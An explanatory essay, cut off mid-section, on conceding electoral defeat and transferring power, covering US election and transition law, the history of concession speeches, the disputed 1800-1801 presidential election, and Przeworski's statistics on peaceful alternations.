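# Conceding Electoral Defeat as a Routine Surrender of Power

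## What does an incumbent give up by conceding defeat?

In democracies where the practice is established, the people who run the government leave office when they lose an election, even though on election night they still direct the ministries and command the armed forces, and the winner does not. Political scientists call the person or party that holds executive office at the time of an election the incumbent, and a change of governing party that results from an election an alternation. A concession is a losing candidate's public statement that he or she has lost. American presidential candidates have made such statements since 1896, first by telegram and later on radio and television.

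Leaving office matters more than conceding defeat, which is the part everyone sees. People often talk as if the two were the same thing.

### Result, concession, departure, handover

Four things normally happen when an incumbent loses. Officials declare a result, the loser concedes, the loser complies with the result by leaving office, and the old administration hands over the offices, files and command of the state to the new one. A loser can comply without conceding. American law treats each of the four differently, so the United States is a good place to study them separately.

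The *Electoral Count Reform Act* (2022) rewrote the rules for declaring the result of a U.S. presidential election. Americans vote for electors, who then vote for president. Normally each state's governor certifies its electors at least six days before they meet in December, and Congress must treat that certificate as conclusive unless a court has ordered a different one. On 6 January, the vice president presides over a joint session of Congress and opens the certificates. An objection needs the signatures of a fifth of each chamber and must claim either that the state did not lawfully certify its electors or that an elector's vote was irregular. It fails unless both chambers separately uphold it. The vice president then announces the totals, and this announcement legally declares the winner.

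The losing candidate has no role in this as a candidate, but sometimes the loser presides, as Al Gore did in 2001 and Kamala Harris did in 2025. The act limits the presiding officer to ministerial duties and denies that person any power to settle a dispute alone.

American law does not oblige the loser to concede. The law professor Elizabeth Joh called conceding traditional and totally symbolic in the 99% Invisible podcast episode *Lame Duck* (2020). The political scientist Amel Ahmed told NPR, in Michigan Public's *After 2020, a candidate conceding an election is no longer a sure thing*, that the law requires the loser to vacate the office but the concession is a ritual. The government-ethics specialist Hana Callaghan explains in *The Ethics of Conceding* that a race ends when the election authority certifies it. Andrew Gillum could therefore concede the 2018 race for governor of Florida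 and then retract his concession. In Georgia that year, Stacey Abrams acknowledged that officials would certify her opponent, Brian Kemp, but refused to concede, and Kemp still became governor.

A US president is legally required to leave office when the term ends, which the Twentieth Amendment sets at noon on 20 January, whether or not a successor is ready (Constitution Annotated, *Twentieth Amendment*, 2022). If nobody has won by then, the vice president-elect acts as president. If there is no vice president-elect either, the job passes to the next official in a line set by statute, beginning with the Speaker of the House. An incumbent who stalled the count would therefore gain no extra time in office, which is why The Conversation describes the amendment as a "hard stop". Donald Trump tried to overturn his 2020 defeat and left without conceding it, but his term still ended at noon on 20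 January 2021.

Legal command passes in that instant, but the rest of the handover takes weeks and needs the outgoing side's help. Until the 1960s each administration improvised it, and the winner's party paid most of the cost. The Presidential Transition Act of 1963 changed that, and the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024) describes what the act now provides. The General Services Administration, the agency that manages federal property, gives the winner's team offices, equipment and money for staff. The winner should also receive, as soon as possible after the vote, a classified summary of security threats, major military and covert operations, and pending decisions on the use of force.

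Transition support starts in November, well before the legal declaration in January, so somebody has to decide whom to treat as the winner. In 2020 an official in the incumbent's own administration made that decision, and the winning team waited more than two weeks for it (Baron, 2022). Congress then changed the rule so that a refusal to concede could not cause the same delay again, according to Government Executive's *The Presidential Transition Law is Getting an Update* (2023). If all the candidates but one have conceded, the remaining candidate gets the support. If two or more have not conceded five days after the election, each of them gets it until the agency is substantially certain of one winner or the formal steps determine the winner.

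A concession still has no legal effect on who becomes president, but it can now settle at once who gets the money and briefings for the transition. The common claim that conceding has no legal effect, which Callaghan made in 2018, is therefore slightly out of date.

### How the custom grew

Defeated presidents were leaving office long before losing candidates gave concession speeches. John Adams left in 1801 after losing to Thomas Jefferson, and the *Time* article excerpted by History News Network contains only a presumption that he said something to Jefferson about it. For most of the nineteenth century, as Slate (2012) notes, candidates pretended not to want the job, and by that pretense they had nothing to concede. Losers who acknowledged defeat did so privately or, later, in the newspapers. Stephen Douglas went further in 1860, when he publicly urged the slave states to accept Abraham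 Lincoln's victory, but he did not contact Lincoln.

William Jennings Bryan, the Democratic candidate of 1896, is usually credited with the first public concession. Two days after the vote, his party's chairman, Senator James K. Jones, told him that the returns pointed to William McKinley, and Bryan wired McKinley that evening. His two-sentence *Telegram to William McKinley Conceding the Presidential Election* ends with the famous line "We have submitted the issue to the American people and their will is law." McKinley wired back his thanks at noon the next day, according to the Ann Arbor Democrat's *Congratulatory Messages*. In a memoir passage quoted in Slate's *When Did Losing Candidates Start Calling the Winner to Concede?* (2016), Bryan wrote that he did not know why anyone should consider the exchange extraordinary, since the two men had stood for different ideas and the people were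 to choose between them.

Jones's own statement that night was much less gracious. He alleged fraud and signs of tampering with the returns in the doubtful states, and he blamed the defeat on coercion by "the money power", including threats of lockouts and dismissals. He then said that Bryan's voters would abide by the result. Since that first public concession, losers have been able to concede without granting that the election was clean.

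According to Slate, Al Smith, the governor of New York, was the first loser both to contact the winner and to address the public. He is also credited with the first concession on radio, after Herbert Hoover beat him in 1928. Smith issued his *Statement Conceding the Presidential Election* (1928), a few written lines professing his belief in majority rule, the day after the vote. The American Presidency Project's *Al Smith* dates his post-election radio address to 13 November, six days later. If that address is the one credited as the first radio concession, its listeners had known the outcome for most of a week.

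In 1940, cinema audiences watched Wendell Willkie concede to Franklin Roosevelt in a newsreel, according to an NPR story carried by WRKF (2020). Willkie was careful about how much he was giving up in his *Post-election Radio Address to the Nation* (1940). He told his voters that Roosevelt was "your President" and "my President", then spent most of the speech on what they should keep opposing, starting with the national debt. Some people had suggested that, with Europe at war, the minority should drop its convictions and join the majority. Willkie called that a totalitarian idea and told the 22 million people who had voted for him to act as a "loyal opposition".

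Adlai Stevenson gave the first concession on live national television in 1952, after losing to Dwight Eisenhower. Stevenson's *Remarks Conceding the Presidential Election in Springfield, Illinois* (1952) contain most elements of later concession speeches: the people have decided, the loser accepts the decision, and supporters should help the winner. He also read out his telegram to Eisenhower, so viewers heard the private courtesy along with the public speech.

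By 2020, conceding was a long-standing custom. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Defeated Presidential Candidates Deliver Concession Speeches* repeats NPR's count of 32 losing candidates who gave concession speeches across 30 elections from 1900, though the oldest entries in the American Presidency Project's *Election Concessions* are mostly telegrams. Some losers were slow or grudging. Charles Evans Hughes took two weeks to wire Woodrow Wilson in 1916, but Wilson's second term still began on schedule.

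### Why it matters who is conceding

None of the four men in that history had ever been president, so each gave up only a claim to the office when he conceded. Smith and Willkie were challengers. Bryan and Stevenson were candidates of the party in office, but the sitting presidents were Grover Cleveland and Harry Truman, respectively.

Hoover was the sitting president when he lost to Roosevelt in 1932, by 472 electoral votes to 59. In his *Message Congratulating Franklin D. Roosevelt on His Victory in the Presidential Election* (1932), sent at 9:30 on election night, he promised "every possible helpful effort". He remained president for almost four months, and was still commander-in-chief and the head of every federal department. Terms still ended on 4 March because the Twentieth Amendment, which the states ratified that winter, did not change the date until the following October.

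In his telegram, he gave up the claim that he was entitled to keep those powers after March. That also removed the best excuse any subordinate could have had for helping him stay. He kept the powers themselves until he complied later.

A sitting president who refuses to concede can still give orders to the government, while a challenger who refuses can only sue, hold rallies and complain. In 1940, Willkie argued against bringing Republicans into Roosevelt's cabinet, saying that an American president's cabinet members are not his colleagues but are "subject to his orders". An American president does not control all of the election process, however, because states run their own elections and governors direct the state police. An incumbent has much more control in countries where the national government runs both the police and the election.

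The form of government also determines how long a beaten incumbent keeps these means. In a presidential system, voters choose the head of government separately, for a fixed term, and the loser serves out that term. In the United States, the inauguration now comes about eleven weeks after the vote. The new president needs this time to choose staff and read the files, but in the meantime someone the voters have just rejected holds the full powers of the office.

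In a parliamentary system the government holds office only as long as the legislature supports it, so a clear defeat can end it in a day. Britain voted out Rishi Sunak's Conservatives on 4 July 2024, and Keir Starmer was prime minister by the next afternoon. A British prime minister who resigns the morning after a defeat concedes and complies within hours, leaving little time to do one without the other. The handover is this fast only when there is a clear winner. After the Belgian election of June 2010, the parties took until December 2011 to form a government, and the outgoing ministers stayed on as caretakers in the meantime.

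Willkie also drew a contrast with Britain, describing its cabinet as a committee of equals chaired by the prime minister. A prime minister who wanted to ignore an election would have to persuade that committee and then a parliament in which the other side now held the majority. An American president has no such committee to persuade, but he does need people to carry out his orders.

A sitting president gives up little by conceding on election night, but a great deal by leaving office afterwards. Adams may have left in 1801 because he was honourable, because he was too weak to stay, because he expected his party to be back in four years, or because he doubted that anyone would obey him if he tried to stay. An observer who saw only the departure could not tell which reason applied, and the reasons support very different predictions about what the next loser will do. It is therefore unclear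 what, if anything, a surrender of power is evidence of.

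## What happened in the American transfer of power of 1800–1801?

John Adams was the first American president to lose an election. In March 1801 he and his party, the Federalists, gave up the presidency to Thomas Jefferson and the Republicans, whom historians often call Democratic-Republicans to distinguish them from Lincoln's later party. George Washington had left office four years earlier, but he did so voluntarily, and his own vice president succeeded him. Many Federalists thought Jefferson would ruin the country, and for a week in February they could still block him from becoming president.

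### Two parties that feared each other

The Federalists had run the national government for most of its short existence. They wanted a strong executive, a navy and good relations with Britain, while the Republicans distrusted central power and sympathised with revolutionary France. The Lehrman Institute's *The Election of 1800-1801* quotes the historian Joanne Freeman, who writes that many people thought they were in "a fight to the death that would destroy the Union". She adds that each side assumed it alone represented the American people. Federalist newspapers linked Jefferson to the bloodshed in France, and Republicans spread a story that Adams planned to start a royal dynasty by marrying his daughter into the family of George III.

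The story about the daughter was nonsense, but some of the fear was reasonable. In 1798, when war with France seemed likely, Federalist majorities in Congress passed the Sedition Act, which made false and malicious criticism of the government a crime. Federal prosecutors used it against Republican editors. The Federalists wrote the act to expire on 3 March 1801, the last day of Adams's term, so a Republican successor could not have used it against them unless Congress passed it again.

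Jefferson had already accepted a narrow defeat in 1796, when Adams beat him by three electoral votes. According to the law professor Bruce Ackerman, quoted by the Lehrman Institute, James Madison suggested that Jefferson could challenge Vermont's four votes, and Jefferson declined. Under the rules of the time the runner-up became vice president, so Jefferson served under Adams for the next four years.

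The Federalists had a chance to change the rules before they lost. In New York the state legislature chose the presidential electors, and in the spring of 1800 the Republicans won the legislature, which promised Jefferson all twelve of the state's electoral votes. In *To John Jay from Alexander Hamilton 7 May 1800*, Hamilton cited a "very solemn obligation to employ the means in our power" and urged Jay, New York's Federalist governor, to call back the outgoing legislature and have voters choose the electors by district, which would have split the votes. Jay did nothing, and noted on the letter that Hamilton was proposing a measure for party purposes that it would be unbecoming for him to adopt. Adams would have stayed in office if he had won five of New York's twelve votes, so Jay's refusal may have mattered as much as anything that happened later in Washington.

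### Why the losers got to choose

Each elector cast two votes for president, with no separate vote for vice president. The candidate with the most votes won if a majority of the electors had voted for him. Each party therefore ran two men, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Thomas Jefferson, Aaron Burr and the Election of 1800* explains. The Federalists ran Adams and Charles Cotesworth Pinckney, and the Republicans ran Jefferson and Aaron Burr, a New York politician. To avoid a tie, at least one elector had to withhold a vote from the party's second man. The Federalists arranged this, but the Republicans did not, according to the National Constitution Center. One Federalist elector voted for Jay, so Adams finished with 65 votes and Pinckney with 64. Jefferson and Burr each received 73.

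Slavery helped to produce those totals. Each state had as many electors as it had members of Congress, and the Constitution counted three-fifths of its enslaved people, who could not vote, towards its seats in the House of Representatives. Historians who have recalculated the result without them usually take about a dozen electors or more away from Jefferson, who beat Adams by eight. Adams would also have lost a few southern electors, but he would probably have won narrowly. This assumes that everything else stayed the same, which is a large assumption because the southern states had insisted on the three-fifths clause before they would join the Union. The Federalists in Congress did not dispute the count on this ground in 1801. New England Federalists did demand an end to the clause at the Hartford Convention of 1814–15, after years out of power.

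The tie sent the choice to the sitting House, whose members had won their seats in 1798 and 1799, when the quarrel with France was helping the Federalists. The Republicans had since won large majorities for the next Congress, but the Massachusetts Historical Society points out that it would not meet until after the new president's inauguration on 4 March. So the party that had just lost both the presidency and Congress would pick the president, but it had to choose between the two men who had tied and could not pick Adams.

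The voting method took away most of the Federalists' advantage. Each state delegation had one vote, and a candidate needed nine of the sixteen to win. The Federalists had more members than the Republicans, but they controlled only six delegations, and two others split evenly.

| | First ballot, 11 February | 36th ballot, 17 February |
|---|---|---|
| Jefferson | 8: Georgia, Kentucky, New Jersey, New York, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, Tennessee, Virginia | 10: the same eight, with Maryland and Vermont |
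| Burr | 6: Connecticut, Delaware, Massachusetts, New Hampshire, Rhode Island, South Carolina | 4: Connecticut, Massachusetts, New Hampshire, Rhode Island |
| Neither | 2: Maryland (4–4) and Vermont (1–1) | 2: Delaware and South Carolina, both blank |

Jefferson needed one more state, and a single Federalist could give him that state. George Baer, a Maryland Federalist, later counted six men who could each have ended the contest at any moment: himself, three Maryland colleagues, Lewis Morris of Vermont, and James Bayard, Delaware's only representative.

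### Thirty-five ballots and some talk of armies

Governor James Monroe of Virginia had an informant in the capital, Samuel Tyler, a member of his council. In *Letter from Samuel Tyler to James Monroe (February 11, 1801)*, Tyler reported that the Federalists had resolved in a private meeting "to put everything to the hazard". He thought the result depended on Bayard, Baer or Baer's colleague William Craik, whose wife was reportedly threatening to renounce him if he did not vote for Jefferson. He added that Joseph Nicholson, one of Maryland's four Republicans, was very ill. Nicholson had himself carried through the snow to the Capitol and voted from a bed, which kept Maryland from going to Burr.

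The House had resolved not to adjourn until it chose a president. It voted through the first night and then on and off for days. Jefferson wrote on 15 February that not one vote had changed.

The Federalists first planned to elect Burr, which was legal, in the hope that he would owe them something. Hamilton, who knew Burr well, opposed the plan. In *Letter from Alexander Hamilton to Gouverneur Morris (January 13, 1801)*, he wrote that "men never played a more foolish game" and asked Morris to show the letter to Bayard in particular. The National Archives features Hamilton's advice prominently in its account of the outcome, but the advice can't have been decisive by itself, because Bayard voted for Burr on all thirty-five failed ballots. Burr's own conduct probably did the plan more harm. He neither withdrew nor promised the Federalists anything, and William Cooper, a Federalist from New York,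 complained on 13 February that Burr would already have been president if he had done anything for himself.

The other plan was to elect nobody. If the House was still voting when Adams's term ended, the country would have no president, and Congress might pass a law putting some federal officer in charge. The Federalists could then have kept the executive for a time without winning the election. Jefferson treated this as the real danger. On 15 February he wrote to Monroe that the Republicans had declared openly that "the day such an act passed, the middle States would arm". He said they had also threatened to call a convention to rewrite the Constitution, and that the word "convention" alone gave the Federalists "the horrors".

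Pennsylvania's governor, Thomas McKean, described his military preparations in *Letter from Thomas McKean to Thomas Jefferson (March 21, 1801)*. He said that he had drafted a proclamation ordering every civil and military officer in the state to obey Jefferson as president, and that he had secured brass field guns and arms for more than twenty thousand men. He would have put the militia on notice and ordered the arrest of any member of Congress found in Pennsylvania who had taken part in what he called "the treason". When he heard that the House had chosen Jefferson, he burned the papers.

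McKean had reason to make his preparations sound impressive. He was writing a month after the event to a new president who had asked him for this story, and in the same letter he recommended several friends who wanted federal jobs. His tenses also show that the arms were ready but the militia had not yet received its warning. There is even less evidence for Virginia. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Thomas McKean (March 9, 1801)*, Jefferson wrote that Virginia "was bristling up as I believe" and that he would get the particulars from Monroe when they met.

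On 21 March, the day McKean described his field guns, Jefferson wrote to the scientist Joseph Priestley that there had been "no idea of force, nor of any occasion for it", because a convention would have repaired the government within weeks. He can't have believed this and also meant what he told Monroe in February. The February letter deserves more weight because he wrote it before the outcome was decided. By the time he wrote to Priestley, he had won and wanted to show how stable the republic was.

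Both men said that the Republicans would have accepted Burr, though unhappily, because the House had a constitutional right to choose him. Jefferson granted that this choice would have gone against what the voters intended. The Republicans would not have accepted anyone whom the electors had not put forward. Jefferson's stated reason was that a successful usurpation would be copied and would soon lead to a dictator. This was easy to say in March, when Burr could no longer be chosen, but it matches the threat that Jefferson reported in February, which was about a law appointing an officer and did not mention Burr.

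The Federalists were also short of soldiers. Congress had enlarged the army in 1798 for the expected war with France, and Hamilton was its second-in-command. Adams then sent a peace mission to France over his own party's protests, and Congress disbanded the extra regiments in the summer of 1800. In March 1801, Jefferson wrote to a friend that it was fortunate the army had been disbanded, and that it was better to reflect on what might have happened otherwise than to explain it.

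### Bayard gives way

Bayard explained his reasons three weeks after the final ballot in *James A. Bayard to Alexander Hamilton*, a letter to a fellow Federalist who had wanted the same result. He said he had gathered all the doubtful votes in the House behind him, so that he could prolong the contest or end it. The other waverers trusted him because he came from a small state that could not defend itself, and they assumed he would never risk the Constitution or the safety of any state. He voted for Burr until he was sure Burr would not commit himself to the Federalists. After that, he wrote, nothing remained except "to appoint a President by law, or have the government without one", and he announced that he would vote for Jefferson.

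Bayard's colleagues were furious. They held several meetings, and by his account everyone admitted that only "desperate measures" were left. Several were willing to take them, and few would openly object. Bayard had deliberately announced his decision without consulting the party, because he expected his colleagues to forgive him sooner for acting alone than for defying a decision they had already made. They decided how to vote on the last ballot only a few minutes before it took place.

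Baer remembered it differently, swearing in 1830 that the Federalists had never considered taking over the government by an act of Congress and that Republican threats of force had not influenced the men who decided the election. He was writing twenty-nine years later to Bayard's son, who was trying to clear his father's name. Bayard had no such purpose in 1801, when he mentioned appointing a president by law as one of the two options left. Even Baer admitted that some of the party's "violent" members would have preferred no president to Jefferson.

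There may also have been a bargain. Bayard later testified that Samuel Smith, a Republican congressman from Maryland, had carried his conditions to Jefferson and brought back satisfactory answers. The conditions concerned the public debt, the navy and the jobs of Federalist officeholders. Jefferson called this "absolutely false" in a private note of 1806, which Monticello reproduces in its catalogue of his library. He insisted that Smith had never put any proposal to him and that he had never authorised any answer.

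Smith's account, also from 1830, would make both Bayard and Jefferson honest. Smith said that Bayard had come to him with three or four points, and that he answered two of them immediately from what he already knew of Jefferson's opinions. He was lodging with Jefferson, and he raised the question of officeholders in conversation without explaining why. The next day he told Bayard what he expected Jefferson to do, but he denied ever claiming to speak for him. This account may be true, though it is also the one that best protects Smith. If it is true, Bayard thought he had terms from Jefferson, who did not think he had given any. The talks had touched on the job of Allen McLane, the customs collector at Wilmington in Bayard's home state, and McLane still held that job long after Jefferson retired.

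On 17 February the Federalists let Jefferson win without any of them voting for him. The Maryland Federalists left their ballots blank, so their four Republican colleagues carried the state. Delaware and South Carolina cast blanks. Tufts University's *1801 President of the United States, House of Representatives, Ballot 36* lists Vermont's Federalist, Morris, as casting a blank too, but Jefferson and Baer both wrote that he stayed away. Connecticut, Massachusetts, New Hampshire and Rhode Island voted for Burr to the end. Bayard blamed one Connecticut member, whose refusal to give up kept the other three states voting for Burr.

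Jefferson took the blank ballots as a declaration of "perpetual war" by the Federalist leaders. He also thought most of their followers had come over to his side during the week, because they had become so afraid of having no government that they were relieved to get his.

### What the Federalists kept

The Federalists gave up the executive and were about to lose Congress, but they still held the judiciary. On 13 February, the third day of balloting, Adams signed the Judiciary Act of 1801. It created sixteen federal judgeships with life tenure and cut the Supreme Court from six seats to five at the next vacancy, which would have denied Jefferson an appointment. Federalists had begun the reform before the election, and it had a practical justification, since Supreme Court justices spent much of the year travelling to hear trials. But because the act passed before Jefferson took office, Adams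 filled the new posts, and he chose Federalists. He had already made John Marshall, his secretary of state, the chief justice, an office Marshall held until 1835.

Jefferson complained that Adams kept filling offices until nine o'clock on the night of 3 March, three hours before his term ended. As president, Jefferson decided to treat the late appointments as void for officers who served at the president's pleasure, but he could not do that with judges. In a letter of 14 March, he wrote that the Federalist leaders had retreated into the judiciary "as a strong hold".

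In one of his late nominations, Adams named Bayard minister to France on the day of the last ballot, but Bayard declined the post.

In other ways the outgoing administration was helpful. Jefferson had feared that its officers would walk out and leave him with empty departments. Instead, the secretaries of the treasury and the navy offered to stay until a date that suited him. At Jefferson's request, Marshall administered the oath of office on 4 March.

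Adams did not attend Jefferson's inauguration. He had left Washington before dawn that morning and never explained why. He and Jefferson had stayed on civil terms through the winter, and the Massachusetts Historical Society notes that Jefferson dined at the President's House while the contest was still open. No custom yet required a defeated president to watch his successor take the oath, so his absence may mean very little. He had complied with the result, and the transfer of power did not require him to attend.

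The Republicans soon took back part of what the Federalists had kept. In March 1802 the new Congress repealed the Judiciary Act and abolished the sixteen judgeships, although the Constitution protects federal judges from removal during good behaviour. Bayard, now in the minority, led the opposition in the House. The Republicans answered that Congress had abolished the courts, not removed the judges. In 1803 the Supreme Court, under Marshall, declined to overturn the repeal. The Federalists therefore accepted a second loss, although they controlled the Court, the only institution that could have resisted it.

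The states ratified the Twelfth Amendment in 1804. Electors have since cast one vote for president and a separate vote for vice president, so running mates can no longer tie with each other. If nobody wins a majority for president, the House still decides, voting by state delegation. That choice fell to the outgoing House until the Twentieth Amendment moved the start of the new Congress to early January.

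### Was it the first peaceful transfer of power?

Americans often call the events of 1801 the first peaceful transfer of power between parties, which is true of the US national government. But Massachusetts had already voted out a sitting governor, James Bowdoin, in 1787, and he left office peacefully. British ministries had also changed hands without violence for most of a century, though usually because they had lost the support of the king or the House of Commons, and seldom because of an election. Jefferson, who had won, made the larger claim to Priestley that "this whole chapter in the history of man is new".

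The transfer was peaceful in the sense that nobody was killed. But a governor had arms ready for twenty thousand men in case the losing Federalists broke the rules, and the Federalists knew that the winners were talking about using force if that happened. The transfer was also incomplete, since the judiciary stayed Federalist.

The Federalists' reasons for giving up power are harder to explain. Some clearly acted on principle. Adams badly wanted a second term and, according to Smithsonian Magazine, expected to die in obscurity at home if he lost. Yet the surviving letters do not show him trying to stay in office, even while members of his party discussed how to keep Jefferson out of it. Jay had refused to bend the rules when doing so might have won the election. The Federalists in the House did not show the same principle, if Bayard described their meetings accurately.

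Fear of force fits the pattern of the votes fairly well, though not completely. Delaware and Maryland, which both border Pennsylvania, gave way, and the four states that never did were all in New England, far from McKean's militia. But Vermont and South Carolina also gave way, with no hostile militia nearby. Delaware had another reason to settle. According to Smith, Bayard said that if the Union broke up, his state could never hope to recover its present advantages. These presumably included its two senators, as many as Virginia had. A convention called by angry Republicans would have put those at risk even without violence, so the threat to rewrite the Constitution may have moved Bayard more than the threat to arm. The Library of Congress' *Jefferson Victorious* likewise says that he feared for the future of the Union.

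The assurances, whatever they amounted to, made it easier for Bayard to settle when he did, and Baer listed them among the reasons Maryland gave way. But they don't explain why Bayard was looking for a settlement. He had told Hamilton that the plan to elect Burr had failed and that he would not support what was left.

Luck played a large part, but it mostly decided which Republican became president. A sick man survived a trip through the snow, and Burr did less for himself than his enemies expected. Bayard thought Burr could have won by deceiving one congressman and tempting two others. If Burr had won, the Federalists would still have lost the presidency unless he had agreed to govern on their terms, which he had just refused to do.

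The Federalists needed a law that the Republicans would obey to keep control of the executive, and the Republicans had said in advance that they would not obey it. Bayard may have held back because such a law would have been wrong or because it would have failed. He had both reasons in February 1801 and does not distinguish between them in his letter.

If any Federalists gave up power because they expected to regain it in four years, they were mistaken. Jefferson won again in 1804 by 162 electoral votes to 14, and the Federalists never won back the presidency. They last ran a candidate for the office in 1816.

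## How often do governments lose elections and leave?

*Acquiring the Habit of Changing Governments Through Elections* (Przeworski 2014) covers about 3,000 elections held around the world since 1788. The first change of party through an election in this record is the American transfer of power in 1801. Few countries followed quickly. Przeworski counts 68 countries that, as of 2008, had never had a peaceful change of party through an election, including China and Russia.

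### Counting by spells

Przeworski's unit of analysis is the electoral spell, a period in which a country regularly holds elections of any kind without a coup, civil war or other major breach of its constitution. Any of these ends the spell, and the count restarts at zero when elections resume. Chile therefore has one spell that ended in 1924 and another that ended in 1973.

Within each spell he counts peaceful alternations, including those in which the loser is the incumbent's chosen successor. He excludes cases where a ruling party replaces its own leader or an opposition wins the vote but never takes office.

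Przeworski (2021), in *The US 2020 Election and Learning from History*, gives the results for 1820 to 2008:

| Alternations so far | Spells that got this far | Still unbroken when the data end | Broke down at this stage | Share that broke down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 423 | 53 | 214 | 51% |
| 1 | 156 | 27 | 26 | 17% |
| 2 | 102 | 17 | 13 | 13% |
| 3 | 72 | 25 | 5 | 7% |
| 4 | 42 | 10 | 4 | 10% |
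| 5 | 28 | 4 | 1 | 4% |
| 6 | 23 | 4 | 1 | 4% |
| More than 6 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0% |

Nearly two-thirds of the spells never had an alternation. Adding up the spells that reached each later row gives 441 alternations, or about one for every seven elections. The true figure is somewhat higher because the last row doesn't count any further alternations in the 18 longest spells.

The first alternation took by far the longest, averaging nine elections, compared with 3.4 more for the second and another 2.3 for the third. But the average of nine counts "elections of any kind", including those in which no opposition could legally stand. It therefore mixes governments that nobody could vote out with governments that voters liked, and does not measure how long a democracy waits.

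Przeworski attributes the pattern to learning. Before the first alternation, a ruling party cannot know what the winners will do to it if it gives up power. Afterwards, the new government has seen its predecessor leave, and the old one has found out whether it survives as a party. He says that first alternations are rare partly because incumbents seldom lose and partly because those who lose often stay. Later ones become more common mainly because governments are more willing to face real competition. On this account, the falling waiting times mainly reflect that willingness and are much weaker evidence of whether a government that has already lost will leave.

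### The spells that broke late

Eleven spells ended after three or more alternations. Five ended after three: Chile in 1924, Germany in 1933, Costa Rica in 1948, and Ecuador and Thailand in 2000. (Przeworski dates the end of Thailand's spell to 2000, although the coup there came in 2006.) Four ended after four alternations: Portugal in 1870, Norway in 1940, the Philippines in 1972 and Sri Lanka in 1982. Chile's second spell ended in 1973 after five alternations, and Italy's ended in 1922, when Mussolini took power, after six.

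Few of these breakdowns were refusals by a beaten incumbent. The clear case is Costa Rica, where the government's allies in Congress annulled a presidential election that the opposition had won, and a civil war followed. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos declared martial law during his last permitted term, and Sri Lanka's government held a referendum to prolong the sitting parliament when an election was due. Both avoided an election, so they had no result to defy. Armies ended both Chilean spells, and a German invasion ended Norway's. A low rate of breakdown is therefore evidence that a country's constitution is durable in general, but only indirect evidence that its election losers accept defeat.

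Przeworski puts the number of alternations that makes a country safe between five and nine. The lower figure leaves out Italy, where the parties arranged the alternations among themselves. Without Italy, the democracy that failed after the most alternations is Chile's, in 1973. The upper figure includes France, where the Vichy regime replaced the republic in 1940 after nine alternations. The threshold describes the worst cases so far and is a poor guide to when a country becomes safe, because one country can change it by several alternations.

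The zero in the last row is also uncertain, because it comes from only 18 spells. If each spell that long had a 15% chance of eventually breaking, all 18 would still survive about one time in twenty. The risk at any single election must be much smaller than 15%, since several of these spells have run for generations.

Przeworski's treatment of the United States also matters. Under his definition, a civil war can end a spell, as one did in Costa Rica. Yet he counts 22 peaceful defeats of the incumbent party since 1800 and describes the American system as having worked for 220 years with few major glitches, so he seems to treat the American spell as unbroken through the 1860s. There is a case for this, since the outgoing Democrats handed the government to Lincoln in 1861 and the Union kept to its election calendar during the war. But seven states had seceded before the inauguration because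 they would not be governed by the winner. If he had coded the war as a breakdown, it would have come after about seven alternations, and the last row would no longer be zero.

### Does the habit protect, or do safe countries acquire it?

A country with a wealthy population and an army that obeys civilians is likely to have many alternations in power and few coups. Its long record of alternations would then reflect its safety without adding to it. The table would look much the same whether or not alternations themselves help prevent coups.

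Suppose that 100 countries start holding elections and that experience never changes their risk of constitutional breakdown. Fifty always have a 90% chance that the constitution breaks down before the next alternation, and the other fifty always have a 5% chance. About 48% of the countries will have a breakdown before a first alternation. Most of the fragile countries are then gone, so the rate among the survivors drops to 13% before the second alternation and 6% before the third. Przeworski's actual figures are 51%, 17% and 13%. The rate in the invented example falls only because fragile countries drop out, though to an observer it would look like a habit taking hold.

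Breakdown rates are also hard to compare across stages because the waits differ. A spell that needs nine elections to reach its first alternation has more chances to break down than one that needs 3.4 to reach its second. Dividing each breakdown rate by the average wait gives a risk of 5% or 6% per election at each of the first three stages, with no decline. This estimate is crude, because many of the spells that broke early probably held fewer than nine elections, in which case the real risk at the first stage was higher. But shorter waits could account for the whole improvement between the second stage and the third.

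Przeworski's regression deals with some of this. It estimates the risk of breakdown across 7,301 observations from 292 spells, and it allows for income per head and for how long the country has been holding elections. Each past alternation goes with a risk lower by about 0.1 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 points to zero. Even if every breakdown in the table were in this sample, the average risk per observation would be only 3.6%, so an effect of that size is worth having after six or seven alternations. But it is a modest effect, and the data barely distinguish it from none. (The same model produced Przeworski's estimate that the United States had about a one-in-a-billion chance of a breakdown in 2020.)

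Income was the right thing to control for first, because rich democracies rarely collapse and also tend to have long electoral records. Without that control, some of the effect of wealth would be attributed to the electoral record. In 1997 Przeworski and Fernando Limongi observed that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976. Since then, Przeworski says, 40 democracies above that income level have existed for a combined total of about 1,300 years, and only Thailand's, which was just above it, has collapsed. He says Venezuela may be another case, depending on when one thinks its democracy ended.

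Countries differ in many lasting ways besides income, such as whether the courts are independent or whether one region wants to secede. Researchers usually account for these differences by giving each country its own term in the regression, so that the estimate compares Chile after three alternations with Chile after one, not with Sweden. Przeworski's table of results lists no such terms. He adjusts the margins of error because observations from the same spell resemble each other, but this doesn't change the estimate.

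Another of his results suggests lasting differences between countries. The regression includes a variable called "electoral spell", which appears to number a country's successive spells, and the risk of breakdown rises with it. If that reading is right, a country whose elections have collapsed before is more likely to have them collapse again than an equally rich country with as many alternations in its current spell. Some countries may have lasting traits that endanger elected governments. Coups could also become a habit, so that countries learn to overthrow governments as well as to vote them out.

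Fixed national traits can't explain everything. Germany's elections broke down in 1933 after three alternations, but West Germany's began in 1949 and have continued without a break through reunification. Much besides electoral experience changed in Germany between 1933 and 1949, though, so the comparison gives the learning theory little support.

A better test would compare countries where the incumbent narrowly lost with countries where the incumbent narrowly won. These countries should be alike in most other respects, since chance decides very close votes. *Electoral Turnovers* (Marx, Pons and Rollet, 2024) makes this comparison for national elections from 1946 to 2018 to measure how a change of government affects a country's later performance. The same method could be used to test whether the next incumbent to lose leaves office. However, a government willing to refuse defeat is also willing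 to falsify a close count, so the worst offenders would appear among the narrow winners.

For now, a long run of alternations in power is good evidence that a country is safe, but the evidence that the alternations made it safe is much weaker.

### Botswana and the alternation rule

Przeworski had met a version of this problem in the 1990s, when he and his colleagues were classifying every regime as a democracy or a dictatorship. To count a regime as a democracy, Alvarez, Cheibub, Limongi and Przeworski required in 1996 that elections fill both the chief executive's office and the seats in the legislature, and that these officials answer to voters rather than to any unelected power. They also required contestation, meaning that the opposition must have some chance of winning and taking office.

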